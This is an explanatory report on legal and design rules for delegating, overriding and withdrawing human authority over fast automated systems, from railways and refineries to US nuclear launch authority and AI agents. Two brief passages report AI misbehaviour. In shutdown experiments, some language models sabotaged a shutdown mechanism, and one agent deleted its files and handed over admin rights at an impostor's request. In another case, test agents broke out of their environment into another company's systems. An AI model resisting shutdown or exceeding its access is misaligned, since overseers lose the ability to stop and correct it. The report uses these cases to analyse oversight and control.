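# Legal rules for delegating and withdrawing human authority over AI systems that act faster than people can intervene

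## What delegation and withdrawal mean when the machine is faster

Delegation means giving a person or a machine the power to act on one's behalf within stated limits. Armies, stock exchanges, airlines and software companies all delegate to automatic systems, and some of those systems can complete an action before any person could judge whether it was right. Examples include air-defence batteries, trading programs and AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can run code, send messages and move money. Before such a system starts, someone must have decided who may switch it on, what it may do without being asked and who may stop it. A rule of succession must also set out who holds the authority when its holder dies, loses the post or does not answer.

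Two more terms come up in every field. Advance authorisation is permission, given beforehand, for a system to act by itself when stated conditions hold. Stop power is the legal power to halt a running system or to order someone else to halt it.

### The person and the loop

Writers on automation usually describe human control by the person's place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches and may veto, while a human out of the loop can do neither. Lawmakers often require human oversight. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price 2023) reports that Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, has collected more than forty policies that prescribe it for such algorithms.

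Crootof and colleagues use "in the loop" for anyone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. Their definition includes people whom others would call "on the loop", and it deliberately doesn't require the person to be effective. They also point out that whether someone is in the loop depends on how the loop is defined. A modern lift has nobody in the loop if its task is to move the car to a requested floor, because lift operators are gone, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. A statute that requires a human in the loop therefore requires very little unless it specifies the loop.

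*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the person can change. It models them on the oracle machine from computability theory, which pauses at certain points to get an answer to a question from an outside source, here a person, and then continues with that answer. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and an order to stop does not count as an output. If the design contains no real questions, the person is doing "trivial monitoring" and can only end the run or let it finish. If there is exactly one real question and it comes at the end, the person takes an endpoint action. If there may be any number of real questions, the interaction is classed as involved.

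Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject the one route on the screen is a trivial monitor, and a driver who picks from several routes takes an endpoint action. In the involved version, the program prompts the driver for her departure time and what she has to bring, and may suggest the train instead.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because every real question gives a person another chance to catch a mistake. But people need time to answer each question, and a fast system cannot wait that often, so its designers will tend to give the supervisor only a stop button.

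### Override, withdrawal and shutdown

An override is a human decision that replaces one action while the system keeps running, as when a clerk cancels a single payment. Withdrawal of authority ends the system's permission to act, whether or not anyone switches it off. Physical shutdown cuts the power or ends the process, but it may leave the permission in place, so that someone can lawfully restart the system.

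A grounding order withdraws permission to operate a machine without shutting the machine down. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred the Boeing 737 MAX from US airspace and US operators from flying it. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their soonest planned landing. Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats the order as a pure emergency halt, made on preliminary evidence before anyone had established the cause. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, once a directive had listed the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

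The opposite case, a shutdown that made matters worse, happened at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes. That night, a fire broke out in the lead locomotive. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away and the train rolled down into the town. The derailment and fire killed 47 people. Shutting down the locomotive had not put the train in a safe state, the condition in which a halted system no longer causes or risks harm.

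The gap between shutting a system down and reaching a safe state is less visible with software. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, and somebody has to close each of them. The agent's authority lies largely in passwords and digital keys. A language model only outputs a request, which a conventional program with access to the account carries out. Revoking that access therefore withdraws the agent's authority in practice, even while the model continues to produce text.

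### The time condition

The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and irreversible harm. A person can prevent the harm only if

**detection time + decision time + execution time < intervention window**

where detection runs from the first detectable sign to the moment the person learns of it, and execution runs from the person's order to the moment it takes effect.

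This example uses invented numbers. A company lets an AI agent pay its bills, and the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts. Ten seconds after the first odd transfer, the money can no longer be recalled. A monitoring program takes 2 seconds to raise an alert, and the supervisor takes 20 seconds to open it, read it and decide. Cutting off the agent's access to the bank takes 1 second.

**2 s + 20 s + 1 s = 23 s, against harm at 10 s**

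The supervisor is 13 seconds late. A better sensor or a quicker switch would not be enough, because her 20 seconds of thought would exceed the window even if detection and execution took no time. To act in time, she would have to decide in under 7 seconds. The company could train her to do that, and training and clearer displays may close the gap where it is small. But a supervisor drilled to press the button within 7 seconds of every alert is no longer judging the alerts, only responding automatically and more slowly than a machine would.

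If the human decision does not fit inside the window, the company has four choices left.

- It can authorise the agent in advance within limits: payments of up to $500, say, to suppliers on a list, and no more than $2,000 in any hour. The supervisor will still be late for any single transfer, but the company has settled beforehand how much it is prepared to lose.
- It can slow the system. If the bank holds every payment for 30 seconds, the harm comes at 40 seconds instead of 10, and the supervisor's 23 seconds fit with 17 to spare.
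- It can let an automatic device do the stopping. That takes the human decision out of the sum, and 2 + 1 makes 3 seconds.
- It can forbid the use and have a clerk pay the bills.

With advance limits and automatic stops, a person makes the judgement earlier, when writing the spending cap or setting the threshold for the stop, without knowing the circumstances in which it will apply. They may set the threshold too low and halt good payments, or too high and let bad ones through. Slowing the system lets a person judge at the time of the action, but gives up some of the speed the company wanted from the agent. Crootof and colleagues count slowing among the legitimate reasons for having a human in the loop, and give the example of high-frequency trading, where regulators could require a person to approve individual trades. In practice, designers combine these approaches by capping what the machine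 may do, stopping it automatically at the cap, and having a person decide whether it may restart.

Railways faced the same timing problem long before computers. When a train stalled, the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard to walk back along the line at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. The execution time was the time this walk took. According to Perez, faster trains needed more distance to stop, so the walk grew longer and the method became impractical. Crews began warning the signalman by telephone or radio instead. They were also given a wire to clip across the two rails, which makes the signalling system register the section as occupied and turns the signals to danger without anyone making a further decision. No rule could shorten the braking distance, so regulators could only set speed limits and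 spacing between trains that allowed them to stop in time.

Detecting a problem can take longer than deciding to withdraw authority. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face blocked the attack but could not tell where it came from. Perez recounts that another four days passed before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. OpenAI could have withdrawn their authority at any point had it known, but for those four days it was still at the stage of detection.

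### Four questions about any stop

Meeting the time condition makes a stop possible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will be entitled or prepared to make it. Perez divides the problem into four questions: what can be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), what evidence justifies a stop (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). A regime can answer one of these questions well and still fail on another. Perez develops the questions through three older machines: the escalator, which has a simple stop; the process plant, which has a sequenced shutdown; and the railway, which has a networked stop.

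Some machines are harder to stop safely than others. An escalator can be stopped with a button, and the worst likely result is that somebody falls. A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or reacting, so cutting the power can cause the release the operator feared. Engineers therefore design the shutdown sequence in advance, and install sensors and valves that bring the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. A stopped train is an obstacle to the one behind it, so stopping it safely means stopping other trains too.

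Who may stop the machine is a separate question, and the rules differ by setting. Anyone present may press the escalator button in an emergency. In an American process plant, federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while a worker who sees the danger has only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every petroleum refinery employee the power to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit the power to order one. Officials' powers also vary. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court. The federal environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when there is no time to sue.

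People with the means and authority to intervene can still misread the evidence. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The 1898 railway rules set a default for one kind of doubtful evidence. A driver who ran over a warning charge and then saw no further signal had to treat the absence as a danger signal. Few rules for newer machines are as clear about how to interpret a missing signal.

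A 2013 incident at Holland Park station on the London Underground shows how knowledge can be split between the people who ask for a stop and the person who decides on it. A motor fault filled a carriage with smoke, and the passengers pulled the alarm. On such trains, an alarm pulled between stations sends a message to the driver, who decides where to stop, instead of applying the brakes. The rule is sensible because the driver and the controllers know things about the line that passengers do not. But the passengers knew about the smoke, and nobody told them that their message had arrived. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

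Even good answers to all four questions do not guarantee that someone will stop the machine. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The stop button was marked and within reach, anyone could have used it, and the danger was obvious. A transit employee finally pressed it, and McCluskey died ten days later. After the transit authority ran a campaign about the buttons, the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, and this time it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about the campaign, but they suggest that a power to stop a machine depends on its holders expecting to use it, and legal text alone cannot create that expectation.

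The older machines also do not resist being stopped, but AI agents may. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covering more than 100,000 trials, in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 per cent of runs. Those tests were contrived. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the rarer faults, at roughly 16 per cent. Agents can also obey the wrong person. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Whether an agent obeys stop orders from anyone or from nobody, the question of who has authority over it remains unsettled. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls outside the agent's reach, which seems right in either case.

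### Authority on paper and authority in fact

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. Taejin Park's *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to companies that take advice from commercial AI systems. When the system draws up the options and frames the trade-offs, it can acquire real authority even though the manager still signs. Part of that authority belongs to the vendor, whose training has already limited how far the recommendations can move, and the customer cannot widen those limits by writing better instructions. Park tested one open model on twenty business decisions with two options each, before and after the training that instils a vendor's chosen values. After that training,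 the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it.

These were invented scenarios about management decisions, and Park's managers had time to think. A supervisor with 7 seconds has less real authority than those managers had. In the bill-paying example, that authority lies mostly with the people who chose the spending cap and set the alarm threshold, because theirs were the only human decisions that could still affect the outcome.

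Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly assign liability for accidents involving robots to a human in the loop rather than to the people who designed or bought the machine. This gives designers a reason to keep a person in the loop even if that person has no effective means of changing the decision. Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish also uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the occupants, because the person shields the system and its makers from blame.

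Crootof and colleagues' military example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control to each other without realizing it. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman saw it was the wrong one. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system across its destroyers.

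In Crootof and colleagues' view, a person may still legitimately bear responsibility for what happens if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A doctor who weighs a program's suggestion before treating a patient can meet that test. The supervisor of the bill-paying agent has the power, and perhaps the information and judgement, but she would need 13 more seconds. By this standard, the responsibility belongs to whoever gave her the job and described it as oversight. Giving her a larger part in the decisions would be fairer, but Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more often a person's answers steer a system, the harder its results are to predict beforehand and explain afterwards.

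### The nondelegation doctrine

American constitutional law has long dealt with transfers of power to a body that knows more than its overseers. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give power to an executive agency only if it also lays down an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a test the Supreme Court stated in 1928. On "major questions", those of great importance, Congress must be extremely explicit about what it is handing over.

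The nondelegation doctrine limits what power Congress may delegate, so it does not bind a bank, or a general with an automated weapon. Writers apply it to AI by analogy. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) names two features of agencies that AI systems share: an agency is more expert than the legislature and courts that oversee it, and its aims may drift from its public purpose. Caputo concludes from the law's response to these problems that delegation should serve specific and limited purposes, and that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might need human design or close human instruction. Courts that cannot judge an agency's technical work can still check whether the agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record, and Caputo proposes similar duties for AI systems.

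Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law fits many AI problems badly. The analysis also concerns a slower kind of AI, which helps to write rules and whose reasons a person can read before anything takes effect. The requirement of an intelligible principle still applies well to fast machines. An advance authorisation should be definite enough for an outsider to tell later whether the machine stayed within it. A list of suppliers and a cap would meet that standard, but "pay the bills sensibly" would not. Judicial review applies less well, because a court can suspend an agency's rule before it takes effect, while a reviewer of the bill-paying agent gets the record after the money has gone and can only change the limits for the next payment.

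## United States nuclear launch authority

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, an arrangement known as sole authority. This power rests on his constitutional role as Commander in Chief and on a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948 and later administrations kept. Congress did not delegate it, so no intelligible principle limits it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) quotes the record of a 1962 conversation in which President Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that "history had given him this power" and that logic gave no reason for the arrangement.

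In July 1945 the Army, rather than President Truman, ordered General Carl Spaatz to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four Japanese cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. This advance authorisation, approved by the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff, listed the targets but set no end date and no limit on the number of bombs. Presidential control of nuclear weapons began after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when Truman ordered the atomic bombings to stop and claimed the decision on any further use for himself.

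### From warning to launch

Knight-Boyle reconstructs today's procedure from official documents, the work of outside analysts and interviews with two former officials. They are General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces, and Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear policy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The government keeps many details secret, and the published timings are estimates.

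The first warning comes from satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large missile's engines almost as soon as it takes off. Ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command, the joint US–Canadian air defence headquarters and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Early-warning teams then report how confident they are that an attack is under way. About ten minutes after launch, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts may pick up the missiles in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles "dual phenomenology". A fault in one kind of sensor should not by itself look like an attack, but the President may decide before the radars have reported.

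Officers add progressively more senior people to an emergency conference, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably call the President at once. The Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command would normally join. If the President wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre convenes a formal "nuclear decision conference". Any of the advisers may be unreachable, and the President need not seek or follow their advice.

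A military aide stays near the President with a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. Lawyers have already checked these options against the law of armed conflict, which requires that an attack be necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians and not cause disproportionate civilian harm. The President can pick one of the options, ask for something else or wait. Strategic Command can plan a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, with a shortened legal review, but planning one with hundreds of weapons would take longer than a crisis allows.

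To give the order, the President reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves to the command centre that the speaker is the President. It doesn't unlock any weapon or show whether his reasons are good. The centre then turns the order into an encrypted message, which could take one minute. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews compare it with a sealed card from their own safe. Crews of land-based missiles could fire two minutes after receiving the order, and submarine crews after about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles in flight.

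In its briefing on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a missile from Russian territory at around 30 minutes, and of one from a submarine near the American coast at perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to decide. Suppose that he waits for the radars and then takes the full ten minutes:

**10 min + 10 min + 1 min + 2 min = 23 min, against impact at 30 min**

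That leaves seven minutes for all the steps not counted in the total, such as finding the President and connecting the call. If a submarine attack arrives in 15 minutes, sending the launch order and carrying it out still takes three minutes, which leaves 12 for warning and decision together.

In the bill-paying example, the only danger was a late decision. Here a fast decision may be worse, because a President who launches on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. Launching before impact saves none of the people under attack. It mainly preserves the option of using the silo missiles, which an enemy can target because they don't move. If the President waits and those missiles are lost, submarines at sea and bombers that have already left their bases could still retaliate.

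The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Critics of prompt launch say that a President who had acted on one of them within 30 minutes would have started a global war. Defenders say that the President can always wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. No rule obliges him to launch, but critics worry about the pressure to decide quickly, which Ronald Reagan described in his memoirs as "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

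William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, and Tom Collina, an arms control analyst, would slow the system down by taking the silo missiles off alert. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail to restart. He also expects that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whoever finished first would be tempted to strike. The political scientist Peter Feaver would use missile defences to allow more time for a decision, but Russia and China already cite American defences as a reason for building new weapons. Meanwhile, Congress has protected the silo missiles, which create the time pressure, by making permanent a requirement that the Air Force deploy at least 400 of them in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the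 New NDAA?*.

### One person decides and several carry out the order

The decision to use nuclear weapons follows single-point command, a design in which one person's order is enough to start or stop a system. Carrying out the order requires multi-person authorisation, a rule that at least *k* of *n* named people must agree to an action. Two officers must turn their keys together to cast one launch crew's vote. Five crews control a squadron of 50 silo missiles, and two votes are enough to launch. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain.

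This two-person rule protects well against a rogue officer, who cannot launch alone, but much less against a bad order from the President. The votes of any two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch its missiles, so blocking a launch would require at least one officer in each of four crews to refuse. Knight-Boyle points out that crews in underground bunkers have almost no information on which to base a refusal. They don't know why the order was given or whether an attack is on its way, and they are trained to presume that an authenticated order is lawful.

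The Congressional Research Service states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the President's launch order. General Mark Milley told Congress in 2021 that, as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he was outside the chain of command for a launch but part of the "chain of communication". He said he would help authenticate the order and make sure the President was fully informed.

Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but in practice only the people at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to exercise it. Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes the President, because missiles are coming, from cases in which the President wakes the military. In the second kind, no attack is under way, so the officers have time to ask questions and bring in other officials. Kehler says he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and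 vital national interests were involved. He considers it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order, but he doesn't rule it out. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

Weaver worries more about a President who is erratic during a war. Fighting makes it easier to argue that a strike is lawful, because the strike may prevent more harm. For example, he would call a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians proportionate if the planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans. The officers who must accept this argument are not lawyers, though lawyers would almost certainly advise them. An officer who refuses a lawful order in wartime can face the death penalty. Any outside review, by an international court or the United Nations Security Council, would come only after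 the strike.

### The dispute over a second approver

Officials have twice tried to add a check on a President's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to check any launch order with him or with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. In the last weeks of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if a nuclear order came. Neither man could lawfully have stopped a launch order. The law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts call a safeguard that depends on military disobedience "unreliable" if it has no clear legal backing.

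Several bills would provide that backing for first use, meaning a nuclear strike that does not answer a nuclear attack. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require congressional approval for any such strike. They filed a version four days after Trump first took office (Ideastream Public Media, 2017) and reintroduced it in January 2025. Representative Scott Peters's bill of May 2025 would require the Secretary of Defense to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. Betts and Waxman propose that the Secretary of Defense certify that the order is valid and the Attorney General certify that it is legal, with both requirements waived under enemy attack. A weaker bill, H.R. 8902, would only require the Secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

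Both sides rely on the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war and to make rules for the armed forces, and makes the President Commander in Chief. Markey and Lieu argue that a nuclear first strike is plainly an act of war, so the choice belongs to Congress. Opponents answer that choosing weapons and targets is a commander's job, and that Congress cannot take it from the President once the country is fighting. Knight-Boyle accepts much of the second argument. She thinks a second official's veto would probably not survive a constitutional challenge, and she objects on democratic grounds to letting an unelected appointee overrule an elected President. She adds that Presidents have often used force without asking Congress, and that the line between first use and a response to an imminent attack would be hard to draw.

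These objections are stronger against some bills than others. Requiring approval by Congress would place the decision with elected officials, and the main difficulty would arise in a war already in progress. Requiring an official to certify that a launch order is legal would give that official less than a full veto, because officers must already refuse an illegal order. It would mostly move that judgement from a general to a member of the Cabinet and put it in writing. But the President appoints and can dismiss Cabinet members, so a determined President might replace one who refused to sign. No court has decided whether Congress may impose any of these rules.

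The dispute over sole authority depends less on time than it first seems, because people who question that authority are concerned with first use, where hours or days may be available. The Congressional Research Service finds that they still agree the President could not consult Congress during a nuclear attack. The practical objection to requiring a second approver is that this person may be dead, out of reach or in disagreement with the President, which could leave the country unable to respond. Betts and Waxman partly answer this by allowing designees to sign. Their exception for enemy attack creates another problem, since officials would have to agree under pressure on whether an attack had begun.

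### When the President is dead, disabled or out of reach

Sole authority also carries the risk that the person who holds it will be unable to act. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the Vice President becomes President if the President dies, resigns or is removed. A President who expects to be incapacitated, for example during surgery, can temporarily transfer power to the Vice President by letter. If the Vice President and a majority of the Cabinet declare in writing that the President is unable to do the job, the Vice President immediately becomes Acting President.

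This last route takes at least nine people, the Vice President and eight of the fifteen department heads in the Cabinet. It is the only way officials can withdraw a living President's nuclear authority against his will without impeaching him. If he contests the declaration and they insist, Congress decides, and keeping him out of power takes a two-thirds vote of both houses. The Vice President continues to act as President while Congress decides. The report on Ideastream Public Media called the procedure cumbersome, and it could hardly be finished in the ten minutes after a missile warning.

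The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 extends the line of succession beyond the Vice President to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the Cabinet, starting with the Secretary of State. The Secretary of Defense, who is sixth in line, helps run the emergency conference but doesn't inherit launch authority just because the President fails to answer.

The Twenty-fifth Amendment and the Presidential Succession Act deal best with a President who is known to be dead or disabled. They help less if he is alive but unreachable, or if nobody knows his condition. After a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, hospital staff who had no contact with his military aide threw away his clothes with the code card in them, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin. Nobody invoked the amendment, so Reagan kept legal launch authority throughout surgery, when he was in no condition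 to use it.

The military has backup command posts on aircraft. If an attack destroys the Pentagon centre, the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can take over its work. The E-6B backs up Strategic Command's operations centre. It can relay orders to submarines and bombers, and its crew can launch silo missiles if the missiles' control centres are out of action. The crews of both aircraft still need an order from someone entitled to give it. Public documents do not cover what would happen if no lawful successor could be found in time.

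### Eisenhower's predelegation

During the early Cold War, Presidents used predelegation, in which a senior commander authorises subordinates to act in advance. Declassified papers show that President Eisenhower turned to it because he had little early warning and no dependable way to send an order quickly. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, he asked the members whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon he had.

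In April 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Broader instructions followed, and he helped draft them because he feared giving commanders too much freedom. The version he approved in 1959 let certain commanders authorise the use of nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if there was no time to consult the President or no way to reach him. Those commanders had to judge for themselves whether the attack was major and whether there was time to consult him.

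Kennedy left the instructions in place. His adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". The instructions set conditions on when a commander could act, but during an attack nobody could check whether he had interpreted them correctly.

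From 1957 to 1968, another set of standing orders, code-named "Furtherance", included instructions for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. China was to be hit even if it had played no part in the attack. In October 1968 President Johnson's senior security advisers all recommended changes, and he accepted them. One change required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

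Later administrations cut predelegation back further. The last formal grant appears to have belonged to the head of the joint air defence command. Until 1992, that commander could use low-yield weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, under strict conditions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. A submarine crew that had lost contact with its superiors could still physically launch its missiles without permission until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded locks to all submarine missiles.

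Kehler says the United States retreated from predelegation because the risks came to outweigh the benefits. Better technology made the retreat possible. Satellites gave earlier warning, and more reliable communications made it less likely that the President would be out of contact. Once the President could decide within the intervention window, predelegation lost its main purpose. Much of the record remains classified, so the public account of the orders and how they ended is incomplete.

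### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union prepared differently for the loss of its leaders, with a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the "Dead Hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. The best-known accounts rely heavily on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems. In his description, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then monitored sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether it was still in contact with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to launch passed to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets to fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

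If that is right, Perimeter automatically passed launch authority to the duty officers once it established that the senior commanders were gone, and the officers chose whether to retaliate. In other accounts, Perimeter launches by itself once its conditions are met. The journalist David Hoffman reported in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but that it was not adopted. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the system's own documents, or tell how free the officers in the bunker were to refuse. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its present design is secret.

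Yarynich defended the system as a restraint, arguing that a leader who knows retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This argument has some force, since the system removes much of the hurry that troubled Reagan. But a false sensor reading combined with a broken communications link could leave the decision to junior officers. The "Furtherance" orders carried a similar danger, because they also made the President's disappearance a reason to fire.

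### Artificial intelligence and section 1638

American officers say they want AI to speed up the work surrounding the President's decision but leave the decision itself to him. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, a 2025 article on the defence news site TWZ, reports several of their proposals. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command would use AI to find the fastest and safest route for an order through a damaged or compromised network. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict when equipment will need maintenance. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, wanted to give the President options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

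All of them promised to keep a human in the loop, but they meant different things by it. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara meant that the President would always decide whether to use a weapon. Neuman spoke of a person who makes sure that the data being sent are correct, since an AI system's output is only as good as its input. Crootof and colleagues' warning about undefined loops applies here, because a promise that the President will decide does not establish who checks the attack warning he relies on.

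Cotton's proposal would also change that decision. With more options, a President might avoid ordering a larger strike than he needs. But planners and lawyers now use some of those two hours to review a new plan, and they would have to review an AI system's proposals in minutes or approve them largely on trust. The President would keep his formal authority, but some of the real authority would move to whoever built the system that selected his options.

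The U.S. Congress addressed AI in nuclear command in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The first part is a "sense of Congress", an expression of opinion, in which Congress welcomes AI in communications, early warning and planning, and urges care that it does not expose critical weapons to compromise. In the second part, a statement of policy, Congress states that the use of AI "should not compromise" the working of weapon systems, the checking of messages from command authorities, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions ...".

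The last phrase concerns what happens after the President has decided. Crews turning their keys are the obvious example of a positive human action, though the section does not define the term. The section assumes that the President makes the decision, and it does not limit AI's role in the warnings or options that reach him. The executive branch made a broader commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the President's decision as well as executing it. A later administration can replace that review without Congress's approval.

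Section 1638 is law, but it is worded as guidance. It uses "should" and contains no prohibition, penalty, reporting duty or spending limit. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section ensures human control, which is a stronger claim than the wording supports. Congress can use the section as a standard when questioning the Pentagon, but an official who departed from it would not clearly have broken a rule.

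The next year's act did little to change this. The Federation of American Scientists' review of the act's main nuclear provisions covers missiles, bombers and new warheads, but mentions no rule on AI in launch decisions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a new Pentagon committee on advanced AI that must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Its tasks include proposing guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making", but the act gives it no dedicated staff or budget.

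President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This was a political commitment with no means of verification, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds it unclear whether either country has taken any step to carry it out. The report also quotes from a statement by the American, Russian and Chinese leaders after they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the quoted passage, the leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI.

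The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a firmer rule. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Markey, Lieu and two other members had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft also sets rules for conventional autonomous weapons, and its passage by the full Congress is uncertain. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

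## Autonomous and defensive weapons under Pentagon Directive 3000.09

Armed forces already let machines fire conventional weapons without a person approving each shot, mostly in air and missile defence. Three well-known US examples are Aegis, which links the radars and missiles of Navy cruisers and destroyers; Patriot, the Army's missile battery for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles; and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence at close range.

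### How a commander authorises automatic fire

Commanders use automatic fire because of the number of attackers as well as their speed. Suppose that a ship's radar first detects low-flying missiles 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, they will hit in about 83 seconds. In this invented case, the software takes 5 seconds to confirm the tracks, an officer takes 15 seconds to approve each shot, and an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target. Stopping a single missile takes 40 seconds, so the officer has time to spare. If four missiles arrive together and she approves the shots one after another, the last interceptor is too late:

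**5 s + (4 × 15 s) + 20 s = 85 s, against impact at 83 s**

If the missiles flew at 900 metres a second, they would hit after 28 seconds, and she could not approve even one shot in time.

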